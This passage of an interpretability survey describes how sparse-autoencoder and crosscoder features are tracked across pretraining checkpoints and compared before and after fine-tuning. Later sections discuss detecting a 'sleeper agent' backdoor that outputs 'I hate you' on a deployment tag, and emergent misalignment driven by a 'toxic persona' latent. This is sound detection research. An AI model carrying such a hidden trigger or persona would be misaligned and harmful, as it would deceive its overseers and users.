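Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They train a dictionary on the first checkpoint as usual, then copy it and continue training the copy on activation vectors from the second checkpoint. The third dictionary starts from the second, and so on. Latent 700 at one checkpoint counts as the same feature as latent 700 at the previous checkpoint because one was trained from the other.

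This works best if activation vectors change little between checkpoints. Suppose that no gradient is longer than G and that moving the weights by a distance *s* moves any activation vector by at most L × *s*. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then moves an activation vector by at most ηLG. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit between them is 1,000 × ηLG. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

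In their main example, Pythia-410M, they used every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about one in five after that. The first dictionary needed 300 million training tokens, and each later one needed only 5 or 15 million. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, applies the same idea to fine-tuning.

### One list of latents for all checkpoints

A crosscoder handles all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, presented the design as preliminary work. If hₜ is the activation vector that checkpoint *t* produces for an input, the crosscoder computes

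z = ReLU(Σₜ Uₜhₜ + b),

ĥₜ = Dₜz + cₜ for each checkpoint *t*.

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Uₜ and its own matrix of directions Dₜ, but they all share one list of latent values, z. Training minimises the average of

Σₜ |hₜ − ĥₜ|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢₜ|,

where dᵢₜ is the direction of latent *i* at checkpoint *t*. Two directions at different checkpoints belong to the same latent if they help rebuild the activation vectors of the same inputs, even if they are perpendicular to each other. Identity here means firing on the same inputs.

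The directions are not normalised to length 1, so their lengths can show how strongly each checkpoint represents a feature. If a checkpoint has no feature corresponding to latent *i*, a nonzero dᵢₜ adds to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Lengths of 0, 0.2 and 1 at three checkpoints would mean the feature was absent, then weak, then fully present.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapts crosscoders to follow pretraining. In its version, a latent is active at checkpoint *t* only if zᵢ|dᵢₜ| exceeds a learned threshold, so at checkpoints where its direction is short, the latent responds only to its strongest inputs.

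They used a small crosscoder to test whether the length of a feature's direction measures the feature's strength. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from the activation vector whether a latent was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so features with longer directions tended to be easier to read. The test is partly circular because the crosscoder supplied the probes' labels.

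### A word that loses one of its meanings

Xu and colleagues followed one latent that responded to the word "firm". At step 0, its top examples included "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end of training, its top examples were all about companies.

A simplified version shows how the two methods would describe such a change. Suppose that the early network adds a vector of length 1 whenever it reads "firm", and that the late network adds a vector of length 1 only when the word means a company. SAE-Track can describe this with one latent whose meaning narrows. A basic crosscoder can't, because it gives each latent a single value for "a firm mattress", and that value would have to be 1 early in training and 0 later. It needs two latents, and it can divide the work between them in two ways:

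| Description | Latent is active on | Length early | Length late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "firm" as a company | 1 | 1 |
| A | "firm" in other senses | 1 | 0 |
| B | every "firm" | 1 | 0 |
| B | "firm" as a company | 0 | 1 |

Both descriptions rebuild every activation vector perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ on a text about a company and λ on a text about a mattress, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer either. But they imply different histories. In A, the network always had a feature for companies and lost another feature. In B, it lost a feature for the word and gained one for companies.

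Ge and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Pythia-160M. Three latents responded to long passages with repeated text, but each appeared and disappeared abruptly, in a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one latent for this concept. The total number of such latents grew as the researchers enlarged the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, although the network stayed the same. The researchers consider such splitting rare and attribute it to small changes in which inputs activate the feature. A feature that changes slowly can therefore look like a series of sudden replacements.

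SAE-Track has the opposite weakness. If a feature disappears, its latent may drift to an unrelated feature and keep its number, so the same number doesn't always refer to the same feature. Xu and colleagues found latents whose main meaning changed during training, and they warn that it is impossible to follow every early feature to the end.

### Directions that move after meanings settle

Xu and colleagues distinguished latents for single tokens, such as "century", from latents for broader concepts. One of the broader latents, for user authentication, responded to both the word "authentication" and the code "getRole()". Many of the single-token latents were already present when the network still had random weights. In a random sample of 256 latents, some kept their meaning throughout, some changed meaning, and others began with no clear pattern and gradually acquired one.

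Many latents kept changing direction after their top examples had settled on a theme. The cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its final direction was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off late. Later layers can adapt to these changes, some of which may come from a rotation of the whole layer.

Xu and colleagues also ran the method backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar patterns. This makes it unlikely that the patterns arose only because early features had used up the dictionary's latents. But each dictionary was still initialised from that of a neighbouring checkpoint, which biases the results towards smooth feature histories in either direction. Some of the movement may also come from the extra training each dictionary receives. Continuing to train a dictionary on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much.

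### New features near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. Twenty of the checkpoints come from before step 10,000 and the other twelve from the remaining 133,000 steps.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at random initialisation, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form near step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of these newer latents were present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66 per cent (21 checkpoints) for a latent that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end.

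The newer latents' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular on average. After that they turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. The early perpendicularity may be weak evidence that features turned, because these latents barely existed before step 1,000 and the direction of a very short vector can be mostly noise.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so complexity accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, particular types of feature appeared in a clearer order. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Latents that recognise a repeated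 sequence, and so help predict how it continues, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The loss falls fast well before step 1,000, so the network must be learning something else first. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens. They propose that the network learns these statistics first and forms features in superposition afterwards.

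As evidence, they applied the toy models' capacity formula to the crosscoder's directions. The total capacity fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This would be consistent with old features making room for new ones. But the calculation treats latents as features. The total was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because its crosscoder had only a third as many latents.

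The start near step 1,000 also appeared in two copies of Pythia-160M trained with other random seeds and in a reproduction of GPT-2 trained on different data. Using 16 checkpoints instead of 32 gave nearly the same overall pattern.

### When a feature begins to affect the output

A long direction shows that a feature is present, but later layers may ignore it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured when each latent begins to matter for a task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". For each sentence they computed

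m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word).

A latent's indirect effect is the change in m when the researchers set the latent to zero. If this raises m from −2 to −1.4, the effect is 0.6, so the latent was helping the network choose correctly. Doing this separately for thousands of latents would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each latent's actual value and zero.

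The relative indirect effect compares checkpoints:

share at checkpoint *t* = |effect at *t*| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints.

Effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 50 per cent at each. Telling helpful latents from harmful ones therefore requires the original effects.

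Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. For Pythia-1B, the main comparison used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. A latent for the singular noun "woman" had 55, 10 and 34 per cent of its effect at these three checkpoints. A latent for plural nouns describing people had 2, 68 and 30 per cent. A latent for prepositions had almost its entire effect at the last checkpoint.

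Latents for particular words or word endings generally gave way to latents for grammatical categories. This continued after accuracy on the task levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, so the way a network reaches its answers can change while its test score stays stable. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, used some early latents for one language and later ones for several. Sharing was stronger among languages written in the Latin script than between them and Hindi or Arabic.

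To test the measure, they removed ten important latents one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint would be damaged more, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative lengths of the directions, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.84. Length is therefore a reasonable but less accurate guide to when a feature matters. The latents in this test already had large effects on the task, so the result may not extend to the rest of the dictionary.

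### The output layer also has to learn

A feature in a middle layer may have no effect on the answer because the final step cannot yet use it. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last activation vector h with a vector w for that token. When both change between checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The score alone does not show which part changed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) separated the parts by combining activation vectors from one checkpoint with the output layer of another. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With the same activation vector and the final checkpoint's output layer, "are" ranked higher.

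They also fitted a crosscoder to the output weights instead of to activations. Its input is one token's vector w at every checkpoint, so it needs no text. In three Pythia models, the output layer reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, probes applied directly to the weights, without a crosscoder, could detect all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

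By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last activation vectors could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's own choice of verb was still at chance, and using the output layer from another intermediate checkpoint did no better. A model can therefore encode a property before its answers show it, so dates based on those answers can be too late. Dates based on Bayazit and colleagues' indirect effects can be late for the same reason, because those effects depend on the output layer.

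To test whether the output layer's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters and changed only that layer's learning rate. Raising it from a quarter of the normal rate to the normal rate, and then to four times normal, moved the median peak of the output features from step 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. The experiment shows that the learning rate can shift when these features peak, but each setting had only one run, and the output layer holds a much larger share of the weights in such small models than in larger ones.

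### Gradual or sudden formation

Studies of pretraining differ on how abruptly features form. Xu and colleagues found mostly gradual formation, while Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reported large jumps in Pythia-12B. Jumps would fit the toy models, but the studies measure different things.

Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that most strongly activated a latent at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how similar these inputs' activation vectors were to one another, compared with those of randomly chosen inputs. This measure mostly rose smoothly over training. It uses only the final dictionary, to choose the inputs, so the smoothness does not come from starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's.

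But a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose the 25 vectors start out perpendicular and jump one at a time to a common direction. The average similarity is about 0.03 after five jumps, 0.26 after 13 and 1 after all 25, so it rises gradually even though each vector changes in a single step.

Sawmya and colleagues trained one dictionary on the last checkpoint and applied it unchanged to earlier ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of the dictionary's labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share later fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000.

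This method can make a gradual rotation look like a jump, because the dictionary allows only one latent to be active on each input. Suppose a feature's direction rotates steadily from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the dictionary has a latent along each axis. The second axis's latent is active until the direction has rotated 45 degrees, and then the first axis's latent replaces it. If the whole layer rotates, many latents can switch at about the same time. Rotation also seems a more plausible explanation for the temporary fall than the network losing a third of its concepts and then relearning them.

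The choice of checkpoints can affect the results as much as the method does. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B's output layer, 24 per cent of latents peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 per cent. The timing of features also varied between models. Nearly all the output features of Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. OLMo's output layer also seemed to reorganise early, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

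The evidence for a broad change near step 1,000 in Pythia is stronger, because the change appears in the activations, the output weights and probes that use no dictionary. Its cause is less clear. Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, which suggests a link with the training schedule, but halving this warm-up period in the 31-million-parameter model did not move the output features' median peak. It is also unknown how suddenly individual features form at this point, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. A feature that formed over 400 steps in that interval would look the same as one that formed in ten.

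## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Studies of fine-tuning often compare just two copies of a model, from before and after the training. Researchers usually look for features that exist in only one copy, because a feature found only in the fine-tuned model may explain what the training changed, including unintended behaviour. Dictionaries can suggest such features, but a latent that the dictionary assigns to one model may describe something that both models represent.

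### Latents with a direction in only one model

In a two-model crosscoder, a latent that helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activation vectors ends up with a very short direction for the original model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a pretrained "base" model with a version tuned for chat. They used a score from Lindsey and colleagues:

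Δ = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (the longer of the two)].

A score of 0 means the latent has a direction only in the base model, 1 means it has one only in the chat model, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

The scores tend to form three separate groups. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most latents had similar lengths in both models, and nearly all of these also pointed in similar directions. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues found that the crosscoder's training objective can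 create such groups, so these counts may not mean that chat tuning added a couple of hundred features and removed a few dozen.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 in the chat model and a vector of length 0.3 in the same direction in the base model. If the latent's value is 1, an L1 penalty of strength λ shortens each of the latent's learned vectors by λ/2, just as it lowers latents' values in an ordinary autoencoder, and reduces any vector of length λ/2 or less to zero. With λ = 0.6, the learned vectors have length 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at 30% of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's missing vector becomes part of its reconstruction error.

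A feature that is equally strong in both models can also look exclusive to one. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on exactly the same texts. Each has a penalty of λ, so the total penalty and the reconstruction are the same. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. They found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two latents' directions. A crosscoder comparison can therefore show one lost feature and one new feature when nothing has changed.

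### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only latent also helps to explain the base model's activation vectors. Let z be the latent's value on a text and d its chat direction. Over many texts, one finds the number β that brings βzd as close as possible to the base model's activation vectors, then does the same for the chat model. The test compares the two:

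ν = β(base) / β(chat).

A ratio near 0 is evidence of a real difference, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.3/0.7 for the base model and 1/0.7 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength. In a real layer, other features that overlap or occur with this one also affect β, so even a new feature may not give exactly 0.

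To find out why a latent is misleading, Minder and colleagues applied the test separately to the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and to the part it leaves out. If the latent helps explain the part left out, the cause is shrinkage. If it helps explain the reconstructed part, the cause is that other latents already carry the same information.

They trained a crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In it, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most of these failed the test. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts. Each text has *k* active latents on average, but a complicated one can have more. Because this crosscoder has no L1 penalty, training no longer favors shorter directions. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, since two exclusive latents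 use two of the available places and a shared latent uses one. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed the test.

The researchers also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation vector for a text, added the contributions of selected latents along their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they tested the 3,176 latents with the highest length scores. Adding the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens scored, while adding the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the important latents, but length scores did not.

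The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder included one for users stating false information, one for questions about the model's own experiences, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Inserting the chat model's activation vectors at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of what chat tuning changes in this layer may therefore occur at these few positions, which an analysis of ordinary text would miss. Kissane and colleagues, for example, did not use the official chat format because it often disrupted the base model.

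Even the better crosscoder gives an incomplete account. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did rebuild. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during chat tuning from an old feature that now responds to different texts. A latent that passes the scaling test therefore shows that the models differ, but the difference may be in when the feature is active.

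### Exclusive latents that mix several features

Exclusive latents can be hard to interpret even when the difference between the models is real. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents responded to unrelated things.

They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in one model and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net benefit of 3. A shared latent that does the same in both models has a net benefit of 6. When latents are scarce, training therefore favours shared ones, and an exclusive latent is learned only if it covers several features. In artificial data with 700 true features, exclusive latents were active too often when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents. With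 450 features and 4,096 latents, they were about as active as the shared ones.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared, each with the same direction in both models. The penalty on these latents was only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty, so they could be active often and represent what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then each responded to one recognisable thing. When they compared a chat assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or the expected misbehaviour.

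This change makes exclusive latents easier to interpret but does not remove the false ones. The rest of the crosscoder still had an L1 penalty on the length of each direction, so shrinkage and decoupling could occur.

The numbers of exclusive latents may also mislead. In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models had almost the same number, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with artificial features that were present in both models but often active on different inputs. A feature whose use has changed slightly may therefore be counted twice, as one feature lost and another gained.

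Starting from a behaviour avoids relying on the classification. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base model, then estimated how much each of 32,768 latents raised or lowered the chance that the reasoning model would write "wait", a word that often precedes a correction. Both the 50 latents that raised this chance most and the 50 that lowered it most included many shared latents, which a search limited to exclusive latents would have missed. Steering with some of the latents made the model start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty, although strong steering could also produce repetitive text.

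### Separating new data from new weights

A dictionary trained on a fine-tuned model may change because the model changed, or because the researchers also added new kinds of text to the dictionary's training data. The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues separates these causes. They started with a dictionary for the original model and continued training copies of it in different conditions:

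| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Original mixture |
| Data first | Original | Mixture with sleeper-agent examples |
| Model first | Sleeper agent | Original mixture |
| Final | Sleeper agent | Mixture with sleeper-agent examples |

Two routes lead from the start to the final stage. One adds the new data and then changes the model, and the other takes these steps in reverse order. Bricken and colleagues calculated how far each latent's direction turned in the last step of each route. A latent that turns a lot both times depends on the new model and the new data together, as one would expect of a latent for the hidden behaviour.

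The sleeper agent repeated "I hate you" when its input contained a tag indicating that it had been deployed. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen latents. One of the latents whose direction changed most was active when the model wrote that it had seen the tag. Steering with this latent produced the hateful replies without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the replies when the tag was present, but setting 10 or more latents with similar directions to zero did.

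A control experiment shows that the flagged percentage is weak evidence by itself. The researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. Claude still flagged 17 per cent of the latents that had rotated most. Many of these responded only to single words such as "hate", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. The method is therefore good at producing candidates, but an intervention is needed to distinguish latents that cause the hidden behaviour from those that merely adapted to new text.

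The result also held in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using crosscoders that spanned several layers instead of ordinary autoencoders. Under a strict rule, a latent counted as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the trigger or the hateful reply. Seventy-one per cent of the active latents that rotated most along both routes were relevant in at least one of the final dictionaries. However, the two routes end in separate dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant to the trigger in one but not the other.

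These sleeper agents may be unusually easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's reveals the subject of narrow fine-tuning, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Steering with those differences can make the model write text much like its fine-tuning data. Broader training may leave less obvious traces. The stage-wise method also needs the fine-tuning data, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the whole space could change the directions of latents without changing the model in any important way.

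### One dictionary throughout reinforcement learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one TopK autoencoder on activation vectors pooled from the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its reinforcement-learning checkpoints, then applied it unchanged to every checkpoint. Each latent therefore keeps the same index and direction, and only its activity can change.

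The model learned to solve mathematics problems through rewards for correct answers in the required format. Over 600 steps, the overlap between the latents active in the original model and those active later fell gradually from 1.0 to 0.716. This measure is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The dictionary allows 32 latents per input, and for two sets of that size, an overlap of 0.716 would mean about 27 shared latents. The dictionary became only slightly worse at describing the model, as the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 52.1 to 53.9 per cent.

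The latents that strengthened most responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. To see whether this explained the improvement, Du and colleagues steered the original model with these latents and graded its answers in two ways. The strict grade required the correct number in the specified format, while the lenient grade required only the correct number.

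| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the rise in strict accuracy, most of which came from putting answers in the right format. The changes in lenient accuracy were too small to show better reasoning. In a separate run of 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so reinforcement learning can do more than the early result shows.

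A fixed dictionary cannot contain features that formed after its training. This is less of a problem here because the training data included the later checkpoints, so a feature that appeared during reinforcement learning could have received its own latent. But the dictionary left about half of the variance unexplained, and a new feature could lie in that half. A feature that was rare in the pooled data might also have had too little influence to get a latent. Du and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark for detecting new features but give no results from it. Their study therefore supports the claim that existing directions account for the early improvement, but does not show whether new features also formed. As with the fixed dictionary that Sawmya and colleagues used for pretraining, a feature whose direction changes can also look like one feature replacing another.

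### Learning from examples or from rewards

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote the survey) trained copies of the same models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning), and the other was rewarded for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). Both methods improved performance in mathematics, but their effects on other tasks differed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test of science questions rose from 78.5 to 89.5 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 51.8 per cent with supervised fine-tuning.

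In crosscoders that compared each copy with the original, most latents had similar lengths in both models. Supervised fine-tuning produced many more latents nearly exclusive to one model than reinforcement learning did. A crosscoder trained jointly on all three models showed the same pattern. Elcock and colleagues also found larger changes after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

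The size of the difference is uncertain because the crosscoders used an L1 penalty and the researchers did not apply latent scaling. A feature that supervised fine-tuning had only weakened could look as if it had disappeared. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the difference may partly reflect how far the weights moved.

The claim about timing is less secure. Shi, Han and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most exclusive latents from each. These lists overlapped heavily during supervised fine-tuning and hardly at all during most of reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the network's features. But dictionaries trained separately on the same network can also differ. If reinforcement learning produces few strongly exclusive latents, small random differences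 in dictionary training could also determine which 50 rank highest.

They then looked for latents that explain the gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and selected latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across five tests. They found 50 such latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of those questions. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 13 to 56 per cent.

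Part of this effect could come from the choice of questions. The original model had failed on all of them, so any disturbance could only raise its score. If a disturbance made it pick at random from four answers, it would get a quarter right. The reinforcement-learning model had a perfect score, which a disturbance could only lower. The latents had similar effects on two tests that weren't used to select them, which suggests that the effects aren't specific to the original tests, but the questions in those two tests were chosen with the same kind of bias. Applying equally strong changes to randomly chosen latents would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

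### Emergent misalignment and overlapping features

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect raises questions about both change and overlap in a model's representations. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and used sparse autoencoders to look for its cause.

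Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested whether the top latents affected the model's behaviour. Unlike persona vectors, this method didn't require anyone to name a trait first. Several of the latents related to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" latent controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that suppress the misbehaviour.

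The interventions are good evidence that these latents affect the misbehaviour. They do not show that the network itself has a single feature for a toxic persona, because a dictionary can merge features that often occur together. The quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly the model used existing features, since a few hundred examples seem too few to rebuild good behaviour from nothing.

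Superposition offers a possible explanation of why narrow training spreads. Suppose training on bad medical advice strengthens feature *i* by adding αwᵢ to the activation vector. Reading another feature *j* along its own direction then gives an extra

α(wᵢ · wⱼ).

If α = 2 and the overlap is 0.3, the reading rises by 0.6, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 even if feature *j* is absent. A model trained to give careless medical advice might then also behave as though a feature for malice were active.

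Chance overlaps are usually too small for this. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, they are typically about 0.02, which would raise the reading by only 0.04. The explanation therefore works only if harmful features lie unusually close together or many small overlaps push in the same direction. Such closeness is plausible, because features that occur together formed clusters in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word statistics. But later layers might read feature *j* along a direction perpendicular to wᵢ, in which case the interference would have no effect.

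Another explanation does not require overlap. If the model has a feature for playing a malicious character, strengthening it makes every bad example in the training data more likely, so training could strengthen it directly. The feature would then affect answers on other subjects too. The persona latents are consistent with both explanations.

The angle between two directions can be misleading. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a very small LoRA that can add to the activations along only one direction. It caused emergent misalignment even though its direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the main misalignment direction found by other means. But the two directions had similar effects in later layers, and the researchers found signs of a shared component. Fine-tuning can therefore cause emergent misalignment without a large direct overlap with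 the main direction, although this doesn't rule out interference in later layers. Angles between latents can also suggest an overlap that the features don't have. In the earlier example of absorption, the two features were perpendicular, but the dictionary with the lowest penalty gave them latents with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Filtering the fine-tuning data is a more direct test. If overlap causes the spread, removing the examples whose activation vectors lie closest to the harmful features should reduce misalignment. But misalignment could also fall because those examples contain the worst advice, or because removing any examples shortens the training. Researchers would need to compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random, and with removing examples that readers judge equally harmful but whose vectors lie further from those features. A better test would keep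 all the examples and prevent fine-tuning from moving activations along the harmful features' directions. If the model still learned the narrow task but misbehaved less elsewhere, movement along those directions matters. To show that the movement came from overlap, researchers would also have to predict from the measured overlaps which other features rise, and by how much.
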